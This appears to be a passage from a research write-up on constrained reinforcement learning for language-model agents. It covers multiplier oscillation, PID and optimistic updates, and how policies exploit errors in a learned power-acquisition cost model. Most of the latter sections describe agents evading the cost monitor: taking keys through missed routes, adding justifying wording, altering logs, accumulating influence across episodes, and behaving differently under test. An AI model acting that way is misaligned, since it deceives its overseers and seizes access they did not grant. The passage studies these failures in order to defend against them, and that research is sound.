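Guarantees about the final policy need stronger conditions. Stooke and colleagues explain that earlier proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so the policy may exceed the cost limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. The documentation for OmniSafe, a code library for constrained reinforcement learning, also describes λ as changing more slowly than the policy. Another option is to train the policy almost to its optimum before each change in λ, but Li and colleagues note that this requires a lot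 of computation.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats constrained training as a special case of a broader problem in which an adversary chooses the worst objective, with λ as the adversary's variable. Its convergence proof for ordinary gradient updates requires the objective to curve in that variable, but the Lagrangian is linear in λ. A developer could add some curvature with a small penalty, δ·λ²/2, but training would then settle at a cost δ·λ above the limit. With δ at 0.001 and λ at 2.34, the excess is 0.23 percentage points, nearly half of a 0.5% budget.

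### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the multiplier update with a PID controller, a standard device for keeping a quantity such as a room's temperature near a target. It sets

λ = K_P·(current excess cost) + K_I·(accumulated excess cost) + K_D·(latest increase in cost)

with λ never below zero. The ordinary rule uses only the accumulated term, which still has to be there, since it is what holds λ at the right level once the cost equals the budget. The proportional term, with weight K_P, reacts at once to a violation and disappears as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term reacts when the cost is rising, even if it is still under the limit.

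In the one-dimensional model, the proportional term adds K_P to β, so the spiral shrinks if α is below β + K_P. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the distance grew by 4.9% per step. A K_P of 0.3 would make it shrink by about 11% per step. A larger β would also damp the cycle, but it would hold the final policy closer to the reference policy. The proportional term would not, because it is zero when the cost equals the budget.

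The experiments used Safety Gym, in which robots pursue goals among hazards. In one of the harder tasks, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, adding a proportional term with a K_P of 1 removed the oscillations at four cost limits while keeping reward high. Stooke and colleagues also compared a wide range of settings in four environments. In all four, the proportional term reduced total violations during training, except when K_I was already high. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

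Raising K_I alone, which is the same as raising α, also made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The first damped model predicts the opposite because it includes a delay that their algorithm avoids by measuring the current policy's cost before changing λ and then updating the policy. Without the delay, the model matches their result. For the same initial error in λ, quadrupling α roughly halves both the length of the cycle and the largest excess cost. However, at a high K_I, λ jumped between extremes, and the robot made less progress on its task and earned less reward.

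These results may not carry over to a rare power cost. With one power grab per batch of 512, K_P would have to be about 500 for the proportional term to raise λ by 1, and λ would drop back at the next batch without a power grab. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noise, but smoothing brings back some of the delay. They also rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, so that multiplying or dividing rewards by ten had almost no effect on training. But in a batch with no power grabs, the cost gradient would be close to zero and the scaling factor could become very large.

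Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that PID control can reduce oscillation but needs careful tuning and does not consistently beat the plain rule. In two of their four navigation tasks, the plain rule matched the best fixed multiplier, and in the other two it did better. They attribute this to learning following a very different course when λ changes, so some movement in λ may be useful.

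A later version of the study covers eight simulated robot tasks with two cost limits each, and ten runs per setting. Over the last 5% of training, the plain rule kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases. The PID controller and a fixed multiplier chosen for each limit each did so in 9.

However, this comparison barely tests the proportional term. The published settings use 0.0001 for both K_P and K_I, with no derivative term. At that K_P, a cost 25 points over the limit adds only 0.0025 to λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. K_I was also 350 times smaller than the plain rule's step size. The controller was therefore in effect a much slower version of the ordinary update. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration and that testing others would reveal more.

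Individual runs varied widely in Spoor and colleagues' experiments. On the HalfCheetah task with a cost limit of 25, the PID controller's average cost across ten runs was 16.8, but the standard deviation was 28.3. Since costs can't be negative, at least one run must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, to make a single run more likely to comply.

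### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose optimistic primal-dual training, which updates the policy and λ using a prediction of where each is heading. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the latest gradient for λ, g(t), with 2g(t) − g(t−1). If the gradient was 3 at the previous step and is 1 now, the update uses −1, so λ starts to fall before the cost returns to the budget.

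If training updates λ itself and not its logarithm, this correction makes the update rule a PID controller with no derivative term and with K_P equal to K_I, because the corrected gradients add up to the usual accumulated violation plus the current one. In the one-dimensional model, the correction cancels one step of delay, which is enough to make the original spiral shrink for any small step size. If the cost data are ten steps old, however, the effective delay only falls to nine.

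Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate of their full method converges to the constrained solution, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs, a policy that stays strictly within every limit, and a reference policy that gives each response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that training can find the best probability distribution exactly at every step. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in the policy updates.

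The assumption about errors covers the policy but not the cost measurement used to update λ. When power grabs are rare, that measurement is the noisiest part of the process. The minimum probability is another weak point, because a response of several hundred tokens can have an extremely small probability even if every token is fairly likely.

The language-model test started from Alpaca-7B and used Safe RLHF's released first-round reward and cost models. Li and colleagues deliberately made ordinary training unstable by setting the policy's learning rate about five times higher than Dai and colleagues had, and the multiplier's at least twelve times higher. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. After training, the optimistic version also scored better on both reward and safety, according to the same models used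 in training.

This shows that the correction can help when step sizes are too large, but not that training at normal step sizes needs it. The experiment also tested only part of the method, since the policy updates were ordinary PPO and only the λ update used the prediction.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Spoor and colleagues question whether reducing violations during training should be the main aim, since a developer can save many versions of the policy and deploy the best one. Violations during training do damage when robots learn in the real world, but the deployed policy matters more for a language-model agent that trains in a secure sandbox.

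A developer who chooses a saved version by reward alone would often pick one of the worst, because in an oscillating run reward tends to be highest when λ is low and the agent takes the most power. A better rule is to run each saved version on tasks that training didn't use, discard those whose cost is over budget, and choose the one with the highest reward of the rest.

When costs are rare, this test needs many episodes to be reliable. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions that all take excess power in 1% of episodes, twice the budget of 0.5%. If each version is tested on 500 episodes, it passes with two violations or fewer, which happens by chance about 12% of the time. There is then a 93% chance that at least one of the 20 passes, and the developer would deploy a policy that exceeds the budget. Testing the chosen version again on 5,000 new episodes would almost certainly catch the mistake,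 because the version would commit about 50 violations where the budget allows 25.

If no version passes, the developer can average λ over several complete cycles and continue training with λ fixed at that value. In the root-key example, the average is about 3.09. The agent would then keep the key in 0.11% of episodes, which is below the budget because λ is at its higher value for most of each cycle. With λ fixed, the KL penalty would let the policy settle.

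## How a policy exploits errors in the cost model

The multiplier λ can converge without oscillating while the policy remains dangerous, because its updates depend on the cost model's scores, not on actual harm. The policy is trained on the same scores, so an error in the cost model distorts both updates. Chittepu and colleagues prove that average cost never rises as λ rises, but their proof uses the learned cost.

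Changing the form of the cost limit does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in the cost model. If the model gives a network takeover a cost of zero, a CVaR limit does not penalise the episode, and RePO trains on it for reward alone. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues evaluated with their own trained cost model, would give high confidence about an average that leaves out the takeover. A fixed penalty multiplies the same wrong score by a constant. Pandit and colleagues change the cost model as well as the penalty, partly because Safe RLHF's cost model heavily penalised certain words regardless of context.

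### How training magnifies an error

At a fixed λ, the best policy gives each episode a probability proportional to π_ref·exp((R − λC)/β). If the cost model underrates an episode by δ, the exponent grows by λδ/β. Compared with an equally rewarding episode that the model scores correctly, the underrated one becomes more likely by a factor of

exp(λδ/β)

With λ = 3, δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 400, compared with 7.4 at λ = 1. A larger penalty on power therefore also increases the advantage of taking power in ways that the cost model misses. Safe RLHF reduces this effect by dividing by 1 + λ. In the ICLR version, the factor at λ = 3 is 4.5, and it can never exceed exp(δ/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

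Take again the agent for which keeping a root key is worth 2 extra points of reward. Suppose it has two ways of keeping the key. The cost model gives one of them the correct cost of 1 and gives the other zero. For every 10,000 clean episodes, the reference policy uses the first way 100 times and the second way once. The multiplier settles where the measured rate equals the budget:

| β | Budget | λ | Keys the model detects | Keys the model misses |
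|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.34 | 0.5% | 0.54% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 3.49 | 0.05% | 0.54% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Cutting the budget to a tenth has no effect on the keys that the cost model misses, and the true rate ends up 12 times the new budget. With β at 0.1, the agent keeps a key in almost every episode while the measured rate is exactly at the limit. In that case, λ would have settled at 2.07 if the cost model had not missed this route. Because the exploit lowers the measured cost, λ falls to 0.99, and it looks to the developer as if the agent can meet the constraint while giving up less reward.

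In Chittepu and colleagues' derivation, a small increase in λ lowers the average score at a rate of Var(score)/β, which can't be negative. By the same steps, real cost falls at a rate of Cov(real cost, score)/β, where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together among episodes with the same prompt. Once the agent uses only the missed route, this covariance is close to zero, so raising λ barely reduces real cost. If the cost model also raises false alarms on clean episodes, the covariance can be negative, and a higher λ then increases real power-taking.

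A policy can exploit random errors as well as systematic ones. If the cost model is right on average, and its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s and independent of reward and real cost, the best policy still favours episodes whose errors happen to be low. The model then underestimates the cost of that policy's episodes by λs²/β on average, which is 1.5 points when s = 0.5, λ = 3 and β = 0.5. A test on the reference policy's episodes would not reveal this, because the average error there is zero.

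Learned scores also get less accurate as the policy moves away from the data used to train them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this for reward models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models on its labels. They counted a policy's response as supported if the smaller model's training data supported every token at that point in the response. The smaller model picked the better of two responses 75.91% of the time for supported responses and 58.10% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. A cost model learns from comparisons in much the same way, so it probably has the same weakness.

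Results from chatbots suggest that such errors need not ruin training, since people judged few of Beaver-v3's answers harmful despite its imperfect cost model. Peng and colleagues' figures are less reassuring. The cost model's estimate of the share of safe answers exceeded GPT-4o's by 20 percentage points for Alpaca-7B and by 39 points after Safe RLHF. GPT-4o rated answers more strictly and was given mostly different prompts, which could explain part of why the gap widened, but a policy that exploited the cost model would also widen it.

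### Safety hacking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) give the clearest analysis of how reward and safety errors combine, in a setting that involves no training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* studies a system that draws N responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned response is unsafe despite passing the safety model.

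The failure can be divided into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses that the safety model wrongly accepts. Amplification happens when the reward model then picks those responses more often than chance would.

Their main theorem compares how often safe and unsafe responses reach very high rewards. Choose any reward threshold. Let a be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above the threshold, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If no sample of the first kind turns up and at least one of the second kind does, the system must return an unsafe response. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

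(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe responses that the cost model wrongly accepts and that outscore every safe response. The probability of an unsafe result is then at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

A low error rate offers little protection when this condition holds. If one sample in 10,000 is a false acceptance with the highest reward, drawing about 30,000 samples gives a 95% chance of returning one. But the condition is hard to meet, as a simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows. In it, 39% of samples were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe samples had a lower true reward, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large, so a few of them got extremely high scores. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the researchers made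 the errors equally large for both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples.

With real language models, the effect was much smaller and depended on the reward model. The researchers drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. They treated the labels from a separate HarmBench classifier as the true safety labels. When they ranked the accepted responses with Safe RLHF's first-round reward model, safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. In most of the failures at 256 samples, a safe response was available but an unsafe one scored higher. When they ranked the same responses with Skywork, a more recent reward model, the rate fell to 6.8%.

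One likely reason is that Safe RLHF trains its reward model on helpfulness alone. A detailed harmful answer can therefore earn a high reward, and only the cost model can penalize it. Labelling helpfulness and harm separately gave Safe RLHF more consistent data, but it also removed a penalty for harm from the reward model that could have offset some of the cost model's errors.

Wachi and colleagues also show what limiting the selection can achieve. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that the filter accepts from the reference policy, and p the share after selection. They prove that

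|p − κ| ≤ √(χ²·κ·(1 − κ))

where χ² measures how far the selection shifts probability among the accepted responses. If κ is 1% and χ² is 1, p is at most about 11%, however many samples the system draws. If χ² is 0, the selection ignores reward and p is exactly 1%. Limiting the shift can thus prevent a small contamination from taking over, but it can't remove the contamination, because it has no information about which accepted responses are unsafe. Nor is the limited method always safer. With Skywork as the reward model and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simply taking the top score.

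### From selecting samples to training a policy

The theorem covers independent samples that a system filters once and ranks once. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search, self-refinement and agents that plan using earlier scores. They suspect that such methods could amplify errors more but have not shown it, and they did not study PPO.

PPO could go further than choosing among N samples, which can raise a response's probability at most N-fold because the response must first appear among the samples. Training has no such limit. In the last row of the table above, the odds of the missed route relative to a clean episode rise by a factor of nearly 500 million. PPO must still find the route before it can reinforce it. If the route appears in one episode in 10,000, PPO finds it about once every 20 batches of 512. But each success makes the route slightly more common in later batches, which doesn't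 happen with independent sampling.

PPO-Lagrangian also penalises each episode according to its cost score, whereas Wachi and colleagues use a filter that either admits or rejects the episode. An agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian can therefore benefit from partial errors in the cost model, such as a score of 0.6 instead of 1, even if the model still classifies the episode as harmful.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and a developer who turns it off loses that protection. A policy that always does something the reference policy does with probability q has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q). If the reference policy does it in one episode in 10,000, that minimum is 9.2. At β = 0.1 the minimum penalty is 0.92 points of reward, less than the key's 2 points, so the route the cost model misses becomes dominant. At β = 0.5 the minimum penalty is 4.6 points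 and the route stays rare.

The theorem's condition on rewards seems more likely to hold for power than for many other harms. Rude language rarely helps an agent finish a task, but extra access sometimes does, especially on hard tasks where few episodes succeed without it. On those tasks, episodes with undetected power grabs may well score highest in the batch.

### Errors to expect with a power cost

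A cost model reduces everything an agent did to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls this "compression" and argues that it makes exploitation likely, because very different conduct can get the same score. Several kinds of error are predictable when the cost model scores power acquisition.

A cost model trained on clear examples of power acquisition, such as an agent planting a root key, may assign almost no cost to a single unneeded permission. An agent that acquires many such permissions separately could end the episode with broad control and a low total cost. Comparing what the agent holds at the end with what it held at the start would catch this, but scoring each step might not.

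The cost model also has to assess whether access was necessary, and its input includes the agent's own explanation. If a sentence about needing the access for a later repair lowers the cost score by 1 point, then at λ = 3 and β = 0.5 training favours episodes that contain it by a factor of about 400. The agent can take as much access as before and change only its wording. A developer could hide the explanations and give the cost model only commands and permissions, but this would also remove some honest reasons for access. An agent with enough access could also alter the logs. Wang and colleagues classify that as exploiting the environment, which goes beyond exploiting the evaluator.

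Influence can build up over many episodes. An agent might leave notes for later runs, or become the only one that understands how a system works, so that staff approve its requests without checking. A cost model that scores each episode separately could correctly rate every one as harmless. Better labels for single episodes would not fix this, because the model would still not measure their combined effect.

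Finally, a policy may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Wang and colleagues list selective compliance among the ways of exploiting an evaluator, and cite evidence that some behaviour of this kind survives later safety training. The factor exp(λδ/β) does not describe this case, because the cost model may be right about every episode it scores. The constraint holds in training but gives little assurance about episodes that the policy can distinguish from training.

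### Retraining on fresh episodes

The most direct remedy is to collect new episodes from the trained policy, label them and retrain the cost model. Exploitation makes the missed route easier to find because it becomes more common. In the example, the route appeared in one episode in 10,000 before training, so a review of 1,000 episodes had about a 10% chance of including it. With β at 0.5, training raises the rate to 0.54%, and the same review would almost certainly include a case. But reviewers have to look at episodes that the cost model did not flag and recognise the route when they see it.

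Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising during training while true quality falls. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy against much smaller reward models over four rounds of retraining, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, but the gains had flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

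Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, presumably because old mistakes stay corrected. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Safe RLHF also retrained its cost model in each round, but used the previous round's policy as the new reference. If that policy has already learned to plant keys that the cost model misses, the next round's KL penalty keeps the new policy close to that behaviour.

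### Ensembles and familiar responses

An ensemble uses several learned models in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for rewards. For a cost, the cautious version takes the highest score from any model. If each of four models independently missed 10% of power grabs, the ensemble would miss only one in 10,000. If they all missed the same 10%, the ensemble would be no better than a single model. The ensemble would also raise more false alarms, up to 1.6% of clean episodes if each model had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

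The evidence suggests that reward models share many of their errors. Dai, Chen and colleagues combined four reward models in two ways, and the policy still overoptimised. They explain that all the models can overrate the same unfamiliar responses. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging their smallest reward models brought no significant gain, but ensembles of models about twice as large came close to the results of pooling all the labels.

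Dai, Chen and colleagues' method keeps the policy to the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training data. When the policy produces a token that this data does not support, they assign that choice the lowest possible value during training. The method achieved the highest true reward at all three reward model sizes, while most alternatives, including the KL penalty, overoptimised.

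The method assumes that the learned model is accurate on familiar responses, and its tests used one reward and no cost. It may also work less well against power acquisition, because an agent can take control with ordinary commands. Each token in a command that copies a key may be common in the training data, even if the agent never used the command to take control in any labelled episode.

### Stopping before the measure fails

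An earlier approach was to stop optimizing a learned measure once it stops being useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. They rewarded similarity to a reference reply in wording and in intent, and used an average of other text-quality measures to represent true quality. As either reward rose, true quality improved up to a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then declined. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

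They then gave each reward its own Lagrange multiplier, which encouraged the policy to reach the proxy point and discouraged it from going past it. The best version scored higher than ordinary PPO and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, although a later variant searched for them within a single run.

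PPO-Lagrangian already does something similar with cost. Once the measured average cost reaches the budget, the λ penalty stops driving it lower, provided the budget is at least the judge's false-alarm rate.

But the real quantity can change while the measure stays steady, because training for reward still pushes the policy towards errors in the measure. When Dai, Chen and colleagues tested Moskovitz and colleagues' method, the learned reward stayed near its threshold while the true reward kept changing. The same could happen with a power cost, as in the table rows where the measured rate equals the budget and the missed keys push the true rate above it.

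To know when to stop training, a developer needs evidence beyond the cost model's scores, such as the small human evaluations in Safe RLHF. *InfoRM* (2024) computes an indicator of overoptimisation from the reward model's internal representation of responses. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they considered needs at least some access to the true objective, and they suggest occasionally pausing training to ask people.

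### Setting the multiplier from human audits

A developer could also use people's judgements to set the multiplier, λ. Updating λ requires only the average cost, which the developer can estimate by having people label a random sample of episodes. The policy update requires a score for every episode, which a learned model can supply at little expense.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) proposed the general form of this split in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. They wanted to train classifiers that satisfy constraints on counts, such as a minimum share of positive predictions for a minority group. A count gives no useful gradient, so they trained the classifier on a smooth substitute and updated the multiplier using the actual count. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) adds that the multiplier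 and the classifier can be trained on separate data. For a power cost, this would mean keeping the audited episodes out of the cost model's training set until the audit is over.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use no learned reward or cost model. They update the multiplier using people's labels of single episodes as harmful or not, and the policy using people's comparisons between episodes. They prove that the method converges to the best policy under assumptions that include finite sets of states and actions and a known formula linking an episode's harm to the chance that a person labels it harmful.

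Using a learned cost model for the policy and audited labels for λ is still a proposal for language-model agents, with no published test. The root-key example suggests it could help when the cost model scores a violation too low but above zero. Suppose the model gives the second way of keeping the key a score of 0.3 instead of the correct 1. With β at 0.5 and a budget of 0.5%, audited labels would move λ to about 2.5, and the true rate would meet the budget. If the score is zero, no value of λ would meet the budget, because the missed keys alone make up 0.54% of episodes, and λ would rise indefinitely. Cotter and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case because it requires a substitute that never understates the real constraint.

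Even then, the audits would warn the developer of the problem. If λ keeps rising and the audited rate stops falling, the developer knows that the cost model is failing to detect some kinds of power acquisition, and can retrain it on examples from the audited episodes. If λ were set from the cost model's own scores, the same run would appear to meet its budget.

The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. Measuring a rate of 0.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points takes some 5,000 audited episodes, and λ could be updated only after each new set was labeled, which adds to the delay that causes oscillation. Reviewing every flagged episode and only a sample of the others would reduce the work. Reviewers can also miss violations, and the policy would learn to exploit their errors much as it exploits the cost model's. A developer could estimate how often reviewers miss violations by mixing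 in episodes with planted ones and counting how many they catch.
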